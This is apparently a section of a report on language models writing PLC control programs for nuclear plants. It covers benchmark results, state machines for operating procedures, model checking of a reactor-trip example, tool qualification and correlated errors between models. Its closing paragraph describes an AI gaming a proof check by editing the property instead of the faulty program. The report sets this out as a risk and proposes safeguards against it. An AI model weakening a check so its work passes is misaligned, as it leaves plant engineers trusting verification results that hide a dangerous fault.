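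Combining several kinds of check works better. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the system from Tu and colleagues and ran it on their 301 tasks with GPT-4o. It wrote correct programs for 138 tasks and wrong programs or none for the other 163. Its own checks accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct and six were wrong. The checks cut the failure rate from 54% of all tasks to 8% of accepted programs, but they also withheld half the correct programs. Withholding correct programs only adds expense, but an 8% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical plant. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably do better.

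Mistakes in the requirements and properties can be just as serious. PLC engineers audited 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues took from earlier work and had to revise 53 of them. Some contained wrong constants or contradictions, and some properties were tautologies, which every program satisfies. Even when a program passes all its properties, an approver still has to check that those properties are meaningful.

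### Comparing the tests

The success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study defines success differently.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 23 | Formal verification | 68% of easy tasks, 42.3% of medium ones |
| Tu and colleagues, single blocks | GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.5-Plus, two DeepSeek-V4 models, two MiniMax models | 117 | At least 80% of formal properties proved | 72.6% on average, 82.1% for GPT-5.5 |
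| Tu and colleagues, plant sections | The same seven | 65 | Agreement with a reference program's outputs | 52.2 out of 100 on average, 65.4 for GPT-5.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, one attempt | The eight listed above | 301 | Every output right at every scan | 74.6% on average, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 |

Tu and colleagues' figure for single blocks is too generous in that a program can break one property in five and still pass. But any property that the verification tool can't settle also counts against the program, which is too harsh. In a separate sample, the tool settled none of the 174 properties of programs with a common type of timer.

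Their plant sections are closer to real engineering work, so the lower scores there are a concern. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and all the checks in place, 17.3% of outcomes were wrong values in tests that pushed a reading past its limits, compared with 7.1% in normal operation. The score also leaves out alarm and fault outputs, which matter most for safety.

Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues feed each program a fixed list of inputs, so a wrong command never changes the next reading. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead connects the program to a simulated machine, with 100 tasks in motion control and materials handling. It counts safety violations separately from failures to finish the task, since a program can complete its task and still do something dangerous along the way.

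None of the results in the table comes from the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so current success rates are probably higher. The studies also don't report how often human programmers fail the same tasks, which a plant owner would want to know before deciding that AI makes too many mistakes.

### Recovering a program from plant records

Some old plants have lost the source code of their control programs but still have records of every input and output. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) had Claude reconstruct programs from such records. Claude received a summary of 4,000 scans and wrote a program, which the researchers ran on the recorded inputs. If the program's outputs differed from the recorded ones, Claude saw examples of the differences and could revise the program. The researchers allowed at most three checks in total.

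The reconstruction matched the recording exactly for 43 of 47 programs. It matched throughout for only 25 of 45 on new random inputs, and for 12 of 47 on inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour. One reconstructed pulse generator matched its recording perfectly but was right on 13% of scans in the rare-behaviour test. Most of the errors were in parts of the program that the recording did not cover.

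For 31 programs that had failed the harder test, adding a recording of rare behaviour raised average agreement on fresh inputs of that kind from 80% to 98%. Their earlier failures were due more to missing evidence in the original recording than to limits in the model's ability.

This work suggests a possible way to handle tasks that have no written rule. Engineers could record a learned controller's behavior and ask a language model to write a readable program that imitates it. Chang and Khan did not try this. They recovered the rules for a pump and a valve from a water-treatment testbed, and the reconstructed program followed new data very closely, but those rules already existed in a PLC. Such an imitation would also be least reliable in situations missing from the recording.

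### Turning operating procedures into state machines

Nuclear plants' operating procedures already contain many written rules for what people should do and in what order. Lauren Fortier, a doctoral student at MIT and a former naval reactor operator, works with Idaho National Laboratory to turn such procedures into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves to another only when a specified event occurs.

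A start-up procedure might be to start a coolant pump, wait for the flow to reach its target and then withdraw the control rods one step. The states could be "pump off", "waiting for flow" and "ready to move rods". The machine moves from "waiting for flow" to "ready to move rods" only when the flow reaches its target. If the pump fails, the machine goes to "stopped" and an operator takes over.

In a master's thesis, Fortier (2025) used state machines to carry out operating procedures on simulators of light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor. Ordinary feedback controllers still adjust the equipment, while the state machine decides when the plant moves to its next stage. Engineers can prove, for example, that the machine can always reach a proper end state, so a procedure can't get stuck, and that it never relies on preventing an event outside its control, such as a pump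 failure. In a separate abstract, Fortier (2025) reports a successful demonstration of a simple version using the systems and procedures of MIT's research reactor.

*Programming for cost efficiency* (Arave, 2024) explains that the software monitors the whole plant and stops the operation if any component malfunctions. This rule is cautious, but the designers must still ensure that the plant is safe at whatever point the operation stops and that someone is available to take over.

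Fortier's state machines contain no AI. MIT MechE's *Working to automate nuclear plant operations*, a profile from July 2026, quotes Fortier as saying engineers don't yet have the tools to validate machine learning for this job. Fortier's current research would let the control system plan its own steps towards a goal. That would make the system more flexible, but reviewers could no longer simply compare its steps with an approved procedure.

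A language model could draft the state machine for engineers to check. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and de Sousa, who had GPT-4o-mini convert ladder diagrams, an older graphical style of PLC program, into charts of steps and transitions. After extra training on 100 examples, the model correctly converted 79% of a mixed set and up to 91% of a simpler one. Accuracy was lower on larger programs. Some errors were typing mistakes that a compiler would catch, but the model also left out whole branches that should run in parallel, which in a reactor procedure could mean that a second pump never starts.

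Procedures written for people are harder to convert than diagrams. Liang (2025) points out that nuclear procedures lack machine-readable links to the controls and displays they mention. Someone has to supply those links before software can carry out the steps reliably, and a wrong link could cause the software to operate the wrong valve.

### Use in industry

Coding assistants for PLCs are already used in industry. Tu and colleagues list products from Siemens and CODESYS, and describe how the robot maker KUKA uses their own system, which is built into the company's engineering software. According to internal project reports, the system cut development time by an average of 45%. That saves roughly two weeks on a typical custom project, which used to take one person about a month to program and debug. Tu and colleagues don't report whether the finished programs had more or fewer faults, and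 engineers still test each program at the plant before it goes into service.

KUKA runs DeepSeek models on its own computers so that confidential designs don't leave the company. A nuclear plant would probably want to do the same, but this may reduce quality, since the two DeepSeek models scored 54.1 and 57.4 on the plant sections, compared with 65.4 for GPT-5.5.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes Spec2Control, a system for the process industries that turns written descriptions of a plant's control logic into graphical programs and loads them onto a controller. Tu and colleagues adapted their 65 plant sections from the ten industrial plants used to evaluate Spec2Control. None of these works reports AI-written code controlling or protecting a nuclear plant.

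The case for having AI write control programs also depends on keeping it away from the working equipment. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* warns that an uncontrolled action by a language model on industrial hardware can cause physical damage. Tu and colleagues' system can load programs and force inputs, which is useful on a test controller but dangerous on a live one. A nuclear plant could confine such a tool to a separate test network and have an engineer install the approved program.

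## Checking AI-written programs before they are frozen

Model checking automatically searches every state a program can reach, and can find dangerous mistakes in AI-written programs that compile and pass their tests. It works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the program, and the nuclear industry already uses it.

### A trip with a faulty reset

Suppose engineers want a reactor to trip when at least two of three pressure signals are high. The trip must then stay on until an operator presses reset, so that the plant doesn't restart by itself when the pressure falls. A language model might write this Structured Text:

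```
TwoHigh := (P1High AND P2High) OR (P1High AND P3High)
           OR (P2High AND P3High);
IF TwoHigh THEN
    Trip := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Reset THEN
    Trip := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

A careful tester could try all eight combinations of the three signals, then let the pressure fall and press reset. The program passes all these tests because none of them involves pressing reset while the pressure is high.

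To use a model checker, engineers first write the property to be checked: at the end of every scan, if at least two signals are high, the trip is on. In many tools, they write this as G (TwoHigh → Trip), where G means "in every scan".

The program has four on/off inputs and remembers one thing between scans, which is whether the trip is already on. That makes 2⁵, or 32, cases for a single scan. In eight of them, at least two signals are high, reset is on, and the scan ends with the trip off. The checker returns one of these cases as a counterexample. In a control room it might happen like this:

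| Scan | P1High | P2High | P3High | Reset | Trip at end of scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Off | Off | On |
| 2 | On | On | Off | On | **Off** |

If the reset button jams, the trip stays off however high the pressure climbs. The correction is to ignore reset while the pressure is high:

```
IF Reset AND NOT TwoHigh THEN
    Trip := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Now all 16 cases with two or more high signals end with the trip on. The check covered both possible starting states, so the result holds for every later scan too.

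The corrected program still has a fault that the property does not cover. Suppose one pressure transmitter fails with its signal stuck low, and technicians then disconnect another for maintenance, which makes its signal low too. Only one signal can now go high, so the program can't trip, however high the pressure rises. The property still holds because it concerns only the signals, not the pressure itself.

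To find this fault, engineers have to add the real pressure and the state of each sensor to the model. They might then check that the trip is on whenever the real pressure is high and every sensor is either working or flagged as faulty. The program fails this check. It passes if it counts each flagged sensor as a high signal, but then the plant trips as soon as two sensors are out of service. The check still doesn't cover a sensor that sticks without being flagged.

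Engineers also need a property that forbids needless trips. Without one, a program that keeps the trip on permanently would pass both checks.

### Larger programs

A checker can list 32 cases, but a program with 240 on/off inputs has roughly 10⁷² input combinations, which is too many to list. Bounded model checking instead turns a fixed number of scans into one large logical formula and uses a solver to look for inputs that break the property being checked. This is good at finding faults, but it doesn't prove that the property holds in later scans.

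A method called k-induction can extend the result to unlimited time. The tool proves that the property holds for the first k scans, and that whenever it holds for k scans in a row, starting from any state, it also holds for the next one. The corrected trip program is easy to prove this way because a single scan from any state is enough.

Properties that depend on a longer history are harder to prove. Suppose two redundant counters count the same pulses, and their outputs should switch on together when the count reaches 24. A proof that starts from any state at all must cover one where the counters stand at 3 and 5. The real program can't reach that state, but if it did, the outputs would later disagree, so the proof fails. It succeeds only if someone adds the fact that the two counts are always equal.

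*ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) tests a tool on this kind of program. The tool found every planted fault but could not prove any of the fault-free versions correct. NuSMV, an older checker that computes which states a program can reach, proved them all correct. An approver may therefore get a proof from one tool when another answers "unknown".

### How quickly the tools work, and on what

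ESBMC-PLC checks programs written as ladder diagrams. On 241 benchmark programs, it proved 127 safe and found violations in 90. It rejected 17 that used features it doesn't support. The other seven passed only if no calculation overflowed, and a further check found overflows in all seven. The median run took 0.031 seconds and the longest took 0.36 seconds.

The tool gave no wrong verdicts by the current answer key, although Dantas and colleagues had corrected one answer in the key after an earlier run produced a different verdict. PLCverif, a separate tool running NuSMV, gave the same verdict on all 207 programs it could run in the comparison. The main weakness of the evidence is that the researchers wrote 217 of the 241 programs themselves. When they collected 413 programs from public code repositories, their tool accepted only 115, and most of those were small.

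Speed comparisons need some care because the gap between tools probably depends a lot on how engineers model a timer. In *ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) checked programs with two timers in under 0.2 seconds, while nuXmv, the successor to NuSMV, took at least 85 seconds. With eight timers, nuXmv reached the two-minute limit without finishing. Yet in the later comparison, PLCverif with NuSMV needed at most two seconds per run, including on programs with timers.

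PLCverif comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which began using it internally in 2019 and released it as open source in 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). CERN was already using PLCverif's method, model checking, before then. Slides from CERN (2016) list 14 problems found by model checking, including four misunderstood requirements. CERN's own tests could not have found six of the 14.

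CERN also checked the safety program for test benches that hold superconducting magnets. The program has 2,000 lines and 240 on/off inputs. Checking each of roughly 30 properties took one or two minutes on average, and the checks exposed mistakes in both the specification and the program.

### Nuclear control logic

The longest record of model checking in the nuclear industry is in Finland, where the research centre VTT has used it on reactor control logic since 2008. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that this work had found 66 confirmed design issues in instrumentation and control (I&C) logic by 2020. They came from the new Olkiluoto 3 reactor, the replacement of control systems at Loviisa, and plans for a plant at Hanhikivi. At Loviisa, the results led to changes in the reactor trip system.

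A third of the issues could make equipment act when it shouldn't. About 30% depended on events happening within milliseconds of each other, and 27% involved an operator doing something unexpected or at a bad moment, as in the reset example. Pakonen judged that the possible effects ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. Many of the scenarios were unlikely, especially in systems that had already been through ordinary checks, but testers tend to miss unlikely combinations.

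Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* gives simplified versions of 22 real cases. In one, an operator could acknowledge an alarm before it occurred, and the alarm then never sounded. In another, a trip had to stay on until someone acknowledged it, but the memory block started up in the "acknowledged" state, so there was no trip if the dangerous condition was already present when the system started. The original model of that logic had only 24 blocks, so small programs are worth checking too.

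VTT's commercial projects left out hardware failures, such as the failed sensor in the trip example. Earlier attempts to include them had made the calculations too large. In *Verification of fault tolerant safety I&C systems using model checking*, Pakonen and Buzhinsky (2019) worked on a way to include them. When VTT later added single failures to models from its projects, the extra computing time was negligible.

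Before such tools were practical, people did much of this work by hand. In the late 1980s, Canada's nuclear regulator was not satisfied with the evidence for the software in the two shutdown systems at Darlington, a power station in Ontario. Three teams checked the software using a method developed by David Parnas. One wrote tables of what the software was required to do, another wrote tables of what the code did, and the third compared them. The work took many person-years and delayed the station's licence. The regulator eventually accepted the software, but required the owner to redesign it because it would be hard to maintain safely.

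At Sizewell B, a large team of analysts used the MALPAS tools to compare the protection system's code with its specification, one procedure at a time. Their findings reportedly led to many more changes in documents than in code. A checker can now do this comparison for a small program in seconds, but someone still has to write down precisely what the program should do.

### When the property is wrong

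A program for a stairwell light, one of the ESBMC-PLC benchmarks, went wrong in several ways. When a sensor detects motion, a timer keeps the light on for 20 seconds. The stated property was that the light is on only while the sensor detects motion or someone has switched it on by hand.

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *K-ESBMC*, found that an earlier version of their checker had skipped the timer and wrongly passed the program, which breaks the property as soon as the sensor stops detecting motion. In all, three of that version's 13 verdicts were wrong. The researchers later concluded that the property was itself a mistake, since the timer is meant to keep the light on after motion stops. The program also had a real fault that the property didn't cover. Pressing the button switched the manual setting on and off again within one scan, so the button never turned on the light.

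A two-motor program in *ESBMC-PLC+* has a similar problem, which the paper does not mention. The program runs motor A, stops it, and then starts motor B. One property forbids both motors from running together, and the other forbids B from running while A is stopped, so a program that satisfied both could never run B. The checker proved the first property and found a violation of the second in 118 milliseconds. Dantas and colleagues describe the violation as a real safety defect, but it is the sequence the program was meant to carry out.

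Engineers can catch contradictions like this by using the checker to confirm that the plant can still reach the states they want, such as motor B running. ESBMC-PLC automatically runs a similar check, testing whether the condition in each property can ever occur. Of 207 properties, it found two whose condition never occurred.

Correct properties can also miss faults if there are too few of them. In *K-ESBMC*, researchers planted small faults in two benchmark programs. The supplied properties caught 11 of the 40 faults that changed a program's behaviour, or 27%. When the researchers wrote both the programs and the properties for the study, the properties caught 44%. Some of the missed faults may have been harmless, but an approver could ask for the same experiment on an AI-written program. If every property still holds after engineers plant a fault that cancels a trip, they need to add a property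 that catches the fault.

### From the verified program to the one that runs

A proof about a PLC program, like a proof about a neural network, can fail on the computer that runs it. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a high-level alarm for a tank. A sensor produces a number from 0 to 1,023, which the program multiplies by 100 to calculate a percentage. The alarm should sound at 80%. The checker proved that it would on a computer with 32-bit numbers. On a small board with 16-bit numbers, which go no higher than 32,767, the checker found a failure at a reading of 898. The product should be 89,800, but it wraps around to 24,264, so the program calculates a level of 23% for a tank that is 88% full.

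The fault is worse than that counterexample suggests, because the wrapped product can't exceed 32,767 at any reading. The calculated level therefore never gets above 32%, and the alarm never sounds. One test on the real board with a full tank would have revealed this, which is a good reason to keep testing on the plant's own hardware even after a proof.

Modelling the hardware badly can also cause false alarms. When the researchers checked 123 programs for 16-bit overflow without limiting the inputs, the tool wrongly flagged 54 of them. One false alarm depended on a sensor reading of −32,764, which the hardware can't produce. Limiting each input to its real range removed the false alarms on all 54 programs.

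Timing proofs depend on how long each scan takes. In one of the ESBMC-PLC experiments, a proof showed that a timer program would respond within 50 milliseconds if every scan took 10 milliseconds, but a single 40-millisecond scan raised the response time to 80 milliseconds. Engineers therefore have to measure or calculate the longest possible scan. Many PLCs also have a watchdog timer that stops the program if a scan takes too long, so designers have to make sure that stopping is safe.

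The compiler is another possible source of error. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs. One compiler they tested, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of computer time, they had found no case in which those steps produced wrong code.

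MTU, a German engine maker, has used CompCert, a verified compiler, for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear plants. However, many PLCs work only with their manufacturer's compiler, so a plant's owner may have to check the compiled program instead. At Sizewell B, analysts compared the machine code in the memory chips with the source code. A verified compiler would not have fixed the tank alarm, because it would have translated the faulty multiplication correctly.

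Finally, engineers have to confirm that the program in the PLC is the one that passed the check. They can calculate a digital fingerprint of the verified file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the PLC, at installation and after maintenance. The checker has to run again after any edit, even to one timer.

### Which tools need their own evidence

Tool qualification means collecting evidence that an engineering tool is reliable enough for its job. IEC 61508 sorts software tools by the harm that a fault in them could do:

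- *T1:* the tool's output can't end up in the running program. An editor for requirements is an example.
- *T2:* the tool tests or checks the program. It can miss a fault but can't add one.
- *T3:* the tool's output becomes part of the running program, directly or indirectly. Compilers are in this class.

A language model that writes PLC code resembles a T3 tool, but qualifying it as one is not realistic. Engineers can test a compiler against a definition of correct translation, whereas a request in ordinary English can have several reasonable translations. The applicant can instead treat the model as an untrusted programmer and rely on the checks that follow.

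That makes the model checker more important. It is normally a T2 tool, yet if it skips a timer, as the early version of ESBMC-PLC did, it can pass a dangerous program and give people false confidence. As with neural-network verifiers, two separately written checkers are safer than one. The current version of ESBMC-PLC rejects most programs it can't translate exactly, which is inconvenient but much safer than translating them approximately.

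Manufacturers' hidden code is harder to check. Siemens, for example, supplies ready-made PLC functions but keeps their inner workings secret. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, had to rebuild such functions from the manual and from simulations. One copy took about 100 lines. The researchers then used PLCverif to check that each copy behaved like the original in every scenario they had simulated. If the original behaves differently from the copy in a scenario that nobody simulated, the proof of the whole program could be wrong.

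### One misunderstanding in three places

Suppose the trip's written requirement includes the sentence "The operator can clear the trip with the reset button." An AI could take this to mean that reset always clears the trip. It then writes the faulty program above, the property "whenever reset is on, the trip is off", and a test that presses reset at high pressure and passes if the trip clears. The program passes the test and the checker proves the property, because the program, property and test all share the same mistake.

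Safety standards deal with this by dividing the work among different people. For example, the program that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues verified keeps workers away from particle beams at an accelerator in Germany. The accelerator's engineers wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another team at CERN verified it. When the verifiers found a difference between the program and the requirements, they reported it to the engineers, who could decide which was wrong.

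Programs written by different people share fewer mistakes than programs written by one person, but they still share some. In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs mentioned earlier, each working alone from the same specification. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. On a million further inputs, the programs failed about 0.07% of the time on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

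AI models may have even more in common than students, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% may not carry over from multiple-choice questions to control programs, but the result is a reason not to count a second model as an independent reviewer.

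Suppose one model writes the program, another writes the properties to check it against, and each misreads 1 requirement in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same requirement about once in 10,000. If half of each model's mistakes come from ambiguous wording that misleads both in the same way, both would misread about 50 requirements in 10,000. Rewriting the ambiguous sentences would then help more than adding a third model.

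The model checker applies fixed rules to whatever property it receives, so it doesn't interpret the requirement as a language model does. But developers now use AI to help build the checkers. Dantas and colleagues used Claude to write and review parts of their tool and its tests, and to review the mathematical proofs before the human authors checked them. They disclose this and tested the result against PLCverif. Such an outside comparison would matter even more if Claude also wrote the control program.

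For a safety-related program, the most useful way to separate the checks from the code is for people to write the main properties the program must satisfy, based on the plant's hazard analysis, before they see the AI's code. A different AI model can then suggest more properties and tests. These can only add to the checks, so a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't weaken the case for the program.

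### Cheaper proofs and the work of specifying

Writing formal properties takes skill that many plant engineers don't have, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Farrell and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn written requirements for nine Lockheed Martin aerospace systems into properties, which the checker ESBMC then tested. The system reached 46.5% verification accuracy, similar to NASA's existing tool but with fewer false alarms. That figure reflects more than the quality of the properties, since 29 of the requirements had no settled answer to begin with, mostly because the calculations were too complex. The models sometimes misread a requirement, and Wang and colleagues concluded that people still have to watch for this.

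Other researchers have AI write the proof as well. *VERINA* (2025), by Zhe Ye and colleagues, tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. On its first attempt, the best model wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks and a correct, complete specification for 51%, but a valid proof for fewer than 4%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, gave models the formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much more of the proof. These models date from 2025, and AI has become far better at machine-checked proofs since then.

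As with proofs about neural networks, an approver doesn't have to trust the author of a proof if an independent program can check it. In the example of the two counters, a language model could suggest the missing fact, that the counts are always equal, and the checker would confirm this before using it. A wrong suggestion would fail the check, so it wouldn't make an unsafe program look safe.

Using AI to write proofs could change which programs are worth proving. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. Few plant owners would pay for that much work on a pump controller. If AI reduces it to a few hours of computing, most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove, which a proof checker can't help with.

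An AI that keeps revising its work until the proof succeeds also introduces a new risk, because it may change the property instead of the program. For the faulty trip, it would only have to change the property to "if two signals are high *and reset is off*, the trip is on". The original program satisfies that property, so the proof would be valid even though the program is still faulty. Engineers should therefore freeze the properties before the AI starts on the program, keep them in files that the AI can't edit, and treat any proposed change as a change to the plant's safety requirements.
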